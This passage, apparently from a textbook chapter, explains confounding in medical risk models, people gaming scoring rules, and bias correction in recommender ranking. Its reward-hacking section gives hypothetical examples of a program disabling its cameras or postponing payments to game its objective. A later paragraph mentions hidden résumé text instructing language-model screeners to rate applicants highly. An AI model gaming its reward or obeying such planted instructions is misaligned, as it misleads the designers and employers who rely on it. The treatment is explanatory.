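The easiest check is to read the model. Caruana and colleagues returned to the Pittsburgh data with a model that adds up separate scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can see each score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are common but much harder to read. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Chest pain and chronic lung disease also seemed to lower risk, perhaps because these patients too got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, says the 1990s neural network had probably learned that chest pain and heart disease were protective, but nobody knew at the time.

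This check depends on someone noticing a strange pattern, and it does not provide the correct number. If the invented hospital set the asthma score to zero, asthmatic patients would get a predicted risk of about 11%, still far below 20%. To do better, its doctors would need evidence from elsewhere about how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients without intensive care.

Testing at a new site can expose a shortcut like the hospital markings, but it may not expose confounding by treatment. The Pittsburgh data already came from 78 hospitals. If hospitals everywhere send asthmatic patients to intensive care, asthma will look protective at new sites too.

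A randomized trial can show whether using a model helps patients, even if the model contains mistakes. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to choose at random which pneumonia patients to send home, since some would be severely ill. They suggested randomly choosing which doctors could see the model's predictions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same design. Such a trial has to be large if the outcome is rare. By the sample-size formula used for comparing error rates, it needs about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 1% to 1.5%, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

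Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reverse a conclusion, and it requires no new patients. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this approach in 1959 to study the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose 1% of pneumonia patients whom doctors sent home died. A hospital wants to send home patients with similar files whom doctors used to admit, provided their risk at home is below 2%. The doctors may have admitted the frailer patients without recording why. If 10% of the patients sent home were frail and 50% of those admitted, and frail patients are r times as likely to die at home, then the admitted patients' risk at home would be

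1% × (0.5 + 0.5r)/(0.9 + 0.1r).

This reaches 2% when r is about 4.3. If only 30% of the admitted patients were frail, r would have to be 11. Doctors may be able to judge whether frailty has that large an effect, even if they cannot measure it exactly. If an r of 5 is plausible and half of the admitted patients may have been frail, the records do not justify sending them home.

In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) developed a form of sensitivity analysis that considers many possible confounders and gives less weight to those that fit the data poorly. They tested it on artificial data based on 165,055 bail cases, for which they knew what would have happened under each decision. It recovered the true effects of different release policies under various conditions, and did better than older forms.

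They also found that a model can sometimes rank people well even when its risk estimates are wrong. If unrecorded information made every defendant's true risk one and a half times the estimate, the order would stay the same and the court would only have to adjust its threshold. In the pneumonia example, however, the order is wrong too. The model estimates a risk of 8% for asthmatic patients and 11% for everyone else, so it ranks asthmatic patients lowest. Their risk without intensive care is 20%, which should rank them highest.

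## Anticipating how people will game the score

In the pneumonia records, doctors had changed the outcomes before anyone built a model. Once a system is in use, the people it scores can also change the inputs. For example, a lender may find that customers who pay their phone bills early usually repay their loans, and start approving more of these customers. When borrowers learn this, unreliable ones start paying their phone bills early too, and early payment no longer predicts repayment as well. Publishers do something similar when they write headlines to suit a feed's ranking system.

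Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the principle that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law concerns measures that worked until someone had a reason to influence them, whereas healthcare cost was a poor measure of need before anyone adapted to it.

Both programs and people can exploit a measure, but the two problems need different remedies.

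### Programs that exploit their own objective

Reward hacking happens when a program earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose a cleaning robot loses a point for every piece of dirt it sees. It loses two points if it cleans a room but leaves two pieces behind, and none if it switches off its cameras. A program that tries different actions and keeps those with the highest reward will therefore learn to switch the cameras off.

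A lender could have the same problem if it let a program set repayment schedules and rewarded the program when few borrowers fell behind within two years. The program could get a perfect result by postponing every payment until the third year.

The designers wrote the objective, so they can change it. They could measure the dirt with a camera that the robot does not control, although the robot might then learn to push dirt under the rug. They can also look for such loopholes in simulations before anyone uses the robot.

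### A game between a lender and its applicants

A lender cannot change its applicants' goals, so it has to predict how they will respond to its scoring rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule first. The Contestant, who knows the rule, can then spend money or effort to change their features before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it needs a rule that still works after people change them.

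Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 10, and those who would score at least 5 without gaming are qualified. An applicant gains 2 units from approval and loses 1 unit for each point they add by gaming. The added points don't make them more likely to repay. If the cut-off is 5, anyone who starts at 3 or above can pass without losing more than they gain. If the lender raises the cut-off to 7, only people who start at 5 or above can do so, and the lender approves exactly the qualified applicants. But a qualified person who starts at 5 now has to give up 2 units to get a loan they would have got under the original cut-off without gaming.

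In a second group, each point takes 2 units, perhaps because its members have less spare time or money. They can gain only one point, so the higher cut-off excludes qualified people who start between 5 and 6. The table assumes 1,000 applicants in each group, with starting scores spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Cut-off | Unqualified people approved in group A | Unqualified people approved in group B | Qualified people refused in group B | Units spent by qualified people |
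|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 |

The lender makes 100 mistakes with a cut-off of either 6 or 7. At 6, the mistakes are bad loans, which cost the lender money. At 7, the lender refuses 100 qualified people in group B, and the total that qualified people in both groups spend on points doubles. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one will choose 7 if it considers only its own profit. Smitha Milli and colleagues study the burden on applicants in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, and Lily Hu and colleagues study differences between groups in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019).

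The lender could instead minimize the error rate of the worse-served group, which is the idea behind *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024). Here that means a cut-off of 6.5, which produces 50 bad loans in group A and 50 wrongful refusals in group B.

The best rule is harder to find when applicants have many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule if costs are "separable". Roughly, this means the cost of a change is a number for where the person ends up minus a number for where they started, as in the example. For general costs, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. These hardness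 results concern the worst cases, and a lender whose rule uses only a few features may not face this difficulty.

### Colombia's poverty index

With a cut-off of 5, the 200 people in group A who start between 3 and 5 all end up at exactly 5. A cluster of people who only just qualify is therefore a sign of gaming. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) found such a cluster in Colombia.

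In the 1990s, Colombia's government created SISBEN, a system for choosing who received welfare benefits. Interviewers went door to door, and a formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and income into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified for subsidized health insurance if they scored 47 or below. Camacho and Conover studied about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

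The government sent the formula to municipal officials sometime after July 1997. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys that had no effect on anyone's benefits showed no jump at the cut-off.

Much of the evidence suggests that local officials, rather than applicants, were responsible for the cheating. Most scores matched when Camacho and Conover recalculated them from the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the final score. They identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same place and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods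 on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31.

The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the theory that politicians traded eligibility for votes. Newspapers reported such trades at the time. Some families also reportedly hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview.

No municipalities were randomly chosen to go without the formula, so this was not an experiment. Residents were also gradually learning that they needed a low score rather than just an interview. But a change in the economy or more careful targeting would not produce a jump at exactly 47, and Camacho and Conover found no sign that either explained it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites the published version of the study for an estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security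 budget.

A model of applicants' costs would not have predicted this, because the people who collected the data were often the ones changing it. Checks on data entry would have helped more than a different formula.

### An experiment with smartphones in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya score applicants on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* whether a scoring rule can account for gaming in advance. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded when they called, texted and used other apps. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income.

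Their method starts from a simple model of gaming. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of a behavior, and it costs a person ½cm² to change that behavior by m units. The person gains most by choosing

m = β/c,

which raises their payment by β²/c without changing their income. If c is the same for everyone, all payments rise by the same amount and the designer can subtract it. If c varies, people who find gaming easy are paid too much relative to everyone else. Halving β halves the weight on useful information but cuts this distortion to a quarter, so the designer should generally give less weight to behaviors that are easy to change.

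The researchers estimated c by paying randomly chosen participants to change one behavior at a time, for example by sending more texts. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours. The participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behavior as the one at the 10th.

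The researchers then trained a standard rule and a robust rule for each characteristic. When the app tried to identify people with high incomes, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent and the robust rule deducted 0.107 cents. According to the model, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule and three fewer under the robust one.

In the last stage, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic. They randomly chose each person's rule and whether to show it to them. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) across all characteristics.

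| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while the disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's. People who could not see the rule often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction that paid more, compared with about 75% among people who saw the rule.

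Neither rule predicted well. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Real borrowers would also have more at stake and more time to learn.

The researchers' model greatly overestimated the damage from gaming. It predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error to $7.78, and that the robust rule's error would be $3.76 lower. The actual difference was $0.51. A lender deciding whether a robust rule is worth the trouble should therefore not rely on the model alone.

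### Résumés written for language models

By 2025, many employers were using language models to compare résumés with job descriptions. Many applicants responded by asking another language model to rewrite their résumé using the advertisement's wording. Some added keywords, or an instruction to rate the applicant highly, in white text that a human reader would not notice.

An employer can defeat hidden text by removing anything from a résumé that would not be visible on a printed page. Rewriting is a harder problem because it sometimes makes a résumé more accurate. For example, an engineer who writes poorly in English may have undersold real skills. Rewriting is gaming only if it makes applicants look better suited to the job than they are.

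Language models also reduce the effort needed to gain points. In the cut-off example, suppose the effort per point in group A falls from 1 unit to 0.4. Applicants can now add five points, so everyone can reach 5, and an employer who wants only the 500 qualified people has to raise the cut-off to 10. All 500 then have to add points, which takes 500 units of effort in total, compared with 200 when each point took 1 unit. Easier gaming therefore leaves qualified people worse off if the employer responds by raising the cut-off. The employer may do better to rely less on résumés and more on supervised tests of the work itself.

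### Secrecy and retraining

Companies often keep their rules secret and retrain their models regularly. Secrecy takes little effort and can work for a while, but determined people can often figure out the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Secrecy also gives an advantage to people who know an insider or can afford an adviser.

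Retraining lets a lender respond to gaming after it happens, but people can then adapt to the new rule. Suppose the lender in the example deals only with group A and raises its cut-off slightly whenever most of the people clustered at the cut-off prove to be unqualified. It will stop at 6, where half of those people are unqualified, and never reach 7, which would approve only qualified people. This is because it considers how people responded to the old rule, not how they will respond to the next one.

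Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where gaming matters a great deal. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,490, but the next round raised it to about 4,210, and the rules were still alternating between better and worse after 1,000 rounds. A robust rule had an error of 6.9, although its designer had accurate information about how the difficulty of gaming varied. In the 2020 version of the study, simulated retraining on data from all past rounds took about 1,000 rounds to approach the robust rule's performance.

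### Costlier signals

The lender can also use features that are harder to change, such as bank records instead of an applicant's own statement of income. If each point costs group A 4 units instead of 1, a cut-off of 5.5 is enough to keep out unqualified people, and qualified people spend 50 units in total instead of 200. The best signals are costly only for unqualified people. If a point costs them 4 units but costs qualified people 1, the same cut-off works and no qualified person spends more than half a unit. But a signal may instead be costly for people who are poor or busy, as in group B.

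To choose such features, a lender needs to know how hard each one is to change. Experiments like the one in Kenya are expensive, so the researchers also asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to payments. In the 2020 version, the costs of changing features estimated from these predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the costs measured in the experiment, but were too low.

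In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report a survey that used hypothetical questions to estimate the cost of changing outgoing texts. The estimate was more than 100 times the measured cost. Even so, their model predicts that a rule using the survey's costs would achieve about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement in predicting income, but no improvement in predicting intelligence.

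### Rewarding real improvement

Some ways of raising a score also improve the target. A borrower who pays off debt to get a better score may also become less likely to default. In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan analyze when a rule can encourage this kind of effort instead of gaming.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on how much of their credit limit they use. With the same effort, an applicant can improve this measure by 1 point by paying off debt, or by 3 points by asking banks for higher limits. The rule therefore rewards asking for higher limits, which doesn't reduce debt. The lender then adds a second measure, total debt, which improves by 1 point if the applicant pays off debt and stays the same if their limits rise. If the measures have weights w₁ and w₂, paying off debt adds w₁ + w₂ to the score and asking for higher limits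 adds 3w₁. Paying off debt is the better choice whenever w₂ is more than twice w₁.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if any reasonable rule can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum like this one can too. Sometimes no rule can, and if a trick improved both measures with less effort than paying off debt, no choice of positive weights would lead people to pay off debt.

The lender also needs evidence that paying off debt reduces the risk of default. Low debt may simply be common among people who were already careful, in which case the apparent benefit is due to confounding. The features that people can usefully improve may not be the ones that predict default best, so the lender may have to accept less accurate scores.

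### Whether to publish the rule

The main argument for keeping a scoring rule secret is that disclosing it helps people game the score, as it did in Kenya. The argument is strongest for fraud detection, where the people most interested in the rule are often those it is meant to catch.

Supporters of transparency reply that people cannot challenge a decision or improve their chances if they do not know how the system works. EU data protection law requires organizations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Osoba and Welser doubt that the public can always understand the algorithms, but they want organizations to disclose which decisions algorithms influence so that people can be more skeptical of them.

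The Colombian case doesn't clearly support secrecy, because the government gave the formula to officials who had both a motive and the means to change the answers. The jump at the cut-off tended to be smaller in places with more newspaper readers and community organizations. Camacho and Conover treat this as suggestive evidence that public scrutiny discourages cheating. Publishing the formula more widely might have helped residents notice the cheating, but it would also have shown families which answers to change.

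A lender can keep its full scoring rule from the public but still tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision and let an independent auditor inspect the rule. It can also decide feature by feature what to publish. It might announce that paying off debt improves the score, because some people will then pay off debt, which is what it wants. It might not announce that sending fewer texts improves the score, because people would send fewer texts without becoming more likely to repay.

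## Learning a ranking from clicks

A lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or posts each person sees, have a similar gap in their data because people can click only on what an earlier version of the system showed them. Search engines that learn from clicks have the same problem.

### How a recommender fills a page

Large recommenders usually work in stages. A fast retrieval stage picks perhaps a few hundred candidates from the whole catalog. A slower ranking model predicts how likely the person is to click on each candidate, or to respond in some other way, and sorts the candidates by that prediction. A last stage may rearrange them, for example to avoid showing five similar films in a row. On Netflix, one algorithm chooses and orders the rows of the homepage, and others order the titles within each row. Aridor, Chou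 and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing there.

Matrix factorization, a common way to make the predictions, gives each person and each item a short list of numbers learned from past behavior. To score an item for a person, the system multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the products. If a person's numbers are 0.9 and 0.2 and a film's are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A film with the numbers 0.1 and 0.9 would score 0.27. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean, though the first might turn out to reflect a taste for comedy. Newer systems use neural networks that take a person's whole viewing history as input.

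Both kinds of model learn from logs of what people did, and these logs are not a fair sample. A film that the retrieval stage never picks gets no clicks, however good it is. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Raw Engagement* that a good title can seem to perform badly just because a new model places it poorly.

The logs are also confounded. A recommender mostly shows comedies to people who already like them, so a person's taste affects both what they see and what they click. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that this also distorts testing. If a new recommender suggests a film that few people have seen, the logs contain few clicks to show that the suggestion was right. Tests on old logs therefore favor recommenders that resemble the one that produced them.

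### Position bias

People are more likely to see and click on items near the top of a list, whatever their quality. Suppose a website shows two items 1,000 times each.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the list | First | Fifth |
| Chance that a person sees it | 100% | 20% |
| Clicks in 1,000 showings | 100 | 40 |
| Clicks per showing | 10% | 4% |
| Clicks per time seen | 10% | 20% |

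A got two and a half times as many clicks as B, but only about 200 people saw B. Of those, 40 clicked, so people who see B are twice as likely to click as people who see A. If the site trains its next model on raw clicks, it will keep A at the top and B in fifth place, even after a million more showings.

The calculation assumes that

P(click) = P(seen | position) × P(click | seen),

so that an item's position affects only whether people see it. People may also click on the first item because they trust the site's judgment. In that case A's 10% overstates its appeal, and B is more than twice as good.

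### Weighting clicks by the chance of seeing them

The chance of observing an outcome is called its propensity. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug, and borrow a method that medical researchers use when they know only some patients' outcomes. Inverse-propensity weighting estimates the average outcome as

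(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ,

where N is the number of cases, yᵢ is an outcome, pᵢ is its propensity, and the sum covers only the outcomes that someone observed. For item B, this gives (1/1,000) × 40/0.2 = 20%. The method works because an outcome with a propensity of 0.2 appears in the data one time in five, and then counts five times. On average, it counts once.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use the same idea to compare ways of ordering a list. They give each possible order a cost:

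cost = Σ (position in the new order)/(propensity at the old position),

where the sum covers every click. A low cost means that the items people want are near the top. With A's clicks counting once and B's five times, putting A first and B second costs 100 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 500, and the reverse costs 400, so B should come first. With unweighted clicks, the costs would be 180 and 240, and A would stay first.

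The formula does not use showings without a click, which helps because a person who did not click may have disliked the item or never seen it.

### Where the propensities come from

A site can estimate propensities by occasionally swapping two results. If 30% of people click an item in first place and 6% click it when the site moves it to fifth, people are a fifth as likely to see a result in fifth place as one in first. The site needs only these ratios, because multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which order is best.

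Joachims and colleagues tried this on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. They estimated that people were about 12% as likely to look at the 21st result as at the first. They then trained one model on weighted clicks and another on unweighted clicks, and mixed the two models' results to see which ones people preferred. The weighted model won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The training data contained only about 7,200 clicks, so the correction helped even on a small site.

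Propensities are harder to estimate when people choose what to watch or rate. Schnabel and colleagues used data from Yahoo in which 15,400 people had rated songs of their own choice and 5,400 of them had also rated ten random songs. They compared how common each rating was in the two sets to estimate how much more often people rated songs they liked. Weighting reduced the average squared error on random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second dataset, 290 people rated coats. There they had to estimate the propensities from facts about the people and the coats, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

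The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes that the method is guaranteed to remove bias only if the propensities are correct, and that estimating them was still an open problem beyond simple cases such as position bias. Weighting also cannot help an item that the site never shows, because that item has no clicks to weight.

### The price of large weights

Weighting makes estimates less certain. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points for A and 6 for B. Suppose a third item is so far down the list that only 1% of people see it, and it gets two clicks in 1,000 showings. Its estimated appeal is also 20%, but one more click would raise that to 30%.

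A common remedy, called clipping, is to set a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, each click on the third item counts as 10 clicks instead of 100. The item's estimate falls to 2%, and an extra click adds only one percentage point. The estimate is much more stable, but if the true figure is 20%, it is a tenth of what it should be.

In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a model trained on unweighted clicks did better than an unclipped weighted model when there was little data. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted model approached the performance of one trained on complete, accurate labels, while the unweighted model hardly improved. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot, so a site that is unsure how many people reach the bottom of the page should use a high estimate.

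### Popularity loops

If two songs are equally good but one gets a few more plays in its first week, a recommender that relies on plays will show that song to more people, and it will get still more plays. This loop resembles the one in policing, where patrols are sent to places with more recorded crime.

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, in which they knew how much each user would enjoy each item. They measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Training a recommender once made similar users' choices slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained it after every round, users' choices became more alike than with ideal recommendations, and kept converging without users enjoying them more. This happened with every method except random recommendations. Users who enjoyed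 their choices least had generally converged the most.

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making the group's choices less varied overall. Suppose four people each listen to a different kind of music, and a recommender leads all of them to listen to the same two kinds. Each person now hears two kinds instead of one, but the group hears two instead of four. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in simulations based on Amazon purchases, where demand also became concentrated on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which models online shopping and music streaming, reports that how often people follow recommendations mainly affects how varied consumption is at the start, rather than how that variety changes over time.

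All of these results come from simulations, partly because outsiders rarely get access to companies' data. A large experiment at Netflix produced more favorable results. For 60 days in 2025, the company split 8.5 million subscribers between a recommender frozen at the start of the test and one that it kept improving. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, measured concentration as the sum of each title's squared share of the total. Compared with the frozen recommender, the improved one reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and the concentration of plays by 1.2%, and it increased viewing hours by 0.37%. Plays shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to those in the middle, with little change for the least popular half.

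Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how the system handles a shortage of data. When it cannot tell which lesser-known title would suit someone, it tends to recommend a popular one. A better algorithm can learn from fewer records, but the least popular titles have too few even for that.

The experiment compared two recommenders over two months, so it does not show the effect of years of retraining or how either recommender compares with having no recommender. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, addressed the comparison with no recommender using a statistical model of Netflix viewing. They estimated that random recommendations would make viewing hardly more varied than it is now, while recommending whatever is most popular would make it much less varied. The risk of concentration therefore seems to depend heavily on the algorithm.

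### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Counting clicks on recommendations therefore overstates a recommender's effect.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, looked for products whose traffic jumped while people's independent interest in the recommended products stayed about the same. Suppose a glove page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on a recommended hat. A television program mentions the gloves, and the page gets 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks on the hat. The program gave nobody a new reason to look for hats, so the recommendation caused the extra clicks, which came from 3% of the extra visits. At that rate, it would cause only 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day.

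The researchers found more than 4,000 such jumps in the browsing records of 2.1 million people. They estimated that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. About 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations, but by this estimate recommendations caused only about 8%. An experiment on a Latin American shopping site had a similar result: turning recommendations on raised page views by 5% to 9%.

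Their estimate covers only Amazon's list of what other customers bought, which was the same for everyone who viewed a given product. Products with sudden jumps were also more popular than most, and e-books were overrepresented among them.

Personalized recommendations may have a larger effect. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that engagement on Netflix would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 4% with the matrix factorization that Netflix used about ten years earlier. People are also more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user who gets no such recommendation. The researchers attributed about 51% of this difference to interest people already had, 42% to Netflix choosing people on whom the recommendation had an unusually large effect, and 7% to the effect it would have on anyone.

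These estimates assume that what Netflix shows is effectively random once the model has accounted for the user's history and the features of each title. In a separate experiment, Netflix randomly changed how prominent different kinds of titles were. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the switching observed.

A recommender trained to predict clicks is not trained to distinguish clicks it causes from clicks that would happen anyway. It may put the next episode of a series at the top of the page when the viewer was already about to search for it.

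### Who gets worse recommendations

In 2018, Michael Ekstrand and colleagues found that recommendation quality differed between men and women in two datasets and by age in one. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson reproduced these results in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021). They found that recommendations were less useful for women than for men, got steadily worse with age, and were better for people from countries with more users in the data. How much people used the service and how popular their choices were also strongly predicted quality. Both varied between groups, so age and sex may not be the direct cause.

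Heavy users can dominate training even when they are a small minority. Suppose 10 of every 100 users click 50 times a week and the other 90 click once. The heavy users supply 500 of the 590 clicks, so a model trained to minimize average error per click gives a tenth of the users 85% of the weight. A large country can outweigh a small one in the same way.

The site can instead give each user equal weight by counting each click from a heavy user as a fiftieth of a click. Like any reweighting, this adds no information about people who click once a week. The site should also report quality separately for each country and for light and heavy users.

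Poor recommendations can shrink a group's share of the data further because badly served users leave, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains. Suppose a site starts with 1,000 users in each of two groups, A and B. It satisfies 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and each month 2% of group A and 10% of group B leave. After a year, group B's share of users has fallen from 50% to 26%. The site's overall satisfaction rate has risen from 65% to 72%, although its service has not improved for anyone.

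### The same click in two countries

Clicks can also mean different things in different places. Suppose mobile data is cheap in country A, so people open many videos out of curiosity and enjoy 30% of them. In country B data is expensive, so people open a video only when they are fairly sure they want it, and enjoy 80%. One video gets 100 clicks from 1,000 people in A, and another gets 60 clicks from 1,000 people in B. About 30 people enjoyed the first and 48 enjoyed the second, but a site that promotes videos worldwide by click rate will choose the first.

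If every click in B is worth more by the same amount, clicks still rank videos correctly within B. They no longer do if the difference depends on the kind of video, for example if people in B open short clips as casually as people in A do. To find out, the site could ask a random sample of viewers in each country whether they liked the videos they opened. But people in different countries may also answer such questions differently.

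*Testing discrimination in practice* warns that clicks and ratings are crude measures of satisfaction and can be biased by demographic group. It describes an internal study of the search engine Bing that tried to separate satisfaction from other differences in how groups behave. The researchers used signs such as whether people reworded a search, which usually means the results were poor. They found no difference in satisfaction between men and women, but mild differences by age.

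### Job ads and the price of reaching women

Sometimes a system reaches one group less often because of prices instead of predictions. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that fewer women than men saw an online ad for careers in science and technology. Women cost more to reach, so an ad system that tries to get the most from a fixed budget shows the ad to more men. *Testing discrimination in practice* gives one hypothesis for the higher price: women click on ads more often and are therefore worth more to advertisers.

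Suppose an employer wants to reach 10,000 men and 10,000 women. The price of showing the ad is spread evenly between 2 and 6 cents for men and between 3 and 7 cents for women, and the platform buys the cheapest views first.

| Budget | Men reached | Women reached | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $237.50 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 33% |
| $462.50 | 7,500 | 5,000 | 40% |
| $900 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

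This can happen even if neither the employer nor the platform considers anyone's sex. The employer could run separate campaigns with a fixed budget for each sex, but targeting job ads by sex may itself be unlawful.

An outsider who sees skewed delivery usually cannot identify the cause. In another study the chapter describes, researchers created simulated Google users and set their sex to male or female. Google showed the male users more ads for a career coaching service that promised large salaries. The researchers could not tell whether the advertiser had targeted men or the ad system had produced the difference.

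### Exploring at random or correcting the logs

A site can deal with biased logs by showing some items at random or by reweighting the clicks it already has. Showing random items gives direct evidence, including about items the recommender would not have chosen, but it makes some people's results worse.

Suppose a site has a million page views. Its usual first item gets a click on 10% of them, and a random item would get a click on 2%. Choosing the first item at random on 1% of pages would lose 800 of the site's 100,000 clicks. Those 10,000 random showings would be enough to measure how people respond to random items on average. But with 1,000 items in the catalog, each would get about 10 showings and an average of 0.2 clicks, which is far too few to judge it.

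To correct for position bias, a site can therefore combine the two approaches. It needs only a small number of random swaps to estimate a few propensities, and can then use those propensities to correct all its ordinary clicks. To learn about individual items, it can choose at random from the most promising candidates instead of the whole catalog.

A site that records the probability of each random choice does not have to estimate these propensities. Guo and colleagues used such records to estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it replaced a homepage row with the next-best alternative. They clipped extreme propensities and required at least 100 observations of each row. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the losses measured in 11 experiments where Netflix removed rows.

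Checks like this matter because a plausible score computed without an experiment can point in the wrong direction. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared such scores with experiments on a chat assistant at Meta. A raw engagement score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons, while a version calibrated against earlier experiments never did. A site could calibrate its corrected click rates in the same way, although the study tested a chat assistant rather than a ranked list.

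A site that explores on the same share of pages everywhere will learn least about its smallest markets. If it explores on 1% of pages, a country with 10,000 page views gets 100 random showings, and one with ten million gets 100,000. Even exploring on every page in the small country would give only 10,000 random showings. The site would usually do better to assume that people in both countries look down a page in a similar way, and use the small country's random showings to check that assumption.

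## Choosing what a ranking system maximizes

Correcting clicks for position bias makes a model's predictions more accurate, but the platform still has to decide how much each predicted response should count. A person might like one post, argue with the author of another, and watch a third to the end without enjoying it. Changing how much each of these responses counts can reorder a feed even if every prediction stays the same.

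### How weights set the order

Many large feeds score each post with a weighted sum,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each p is the predicted chance that the person will respond in a certain way, and each w is the weight the platform gives that response. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 8%. A like has a weight of 1.

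| Weight of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | A |
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 | Tie |
| 15 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.04 + 1.20 = 1.24 | B |

A more accurate model would not show which weight is right. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

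### Facebook's and X's weights

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing internal documents, that Facebook's point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. The Washington Post reported that Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, after staff found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation.
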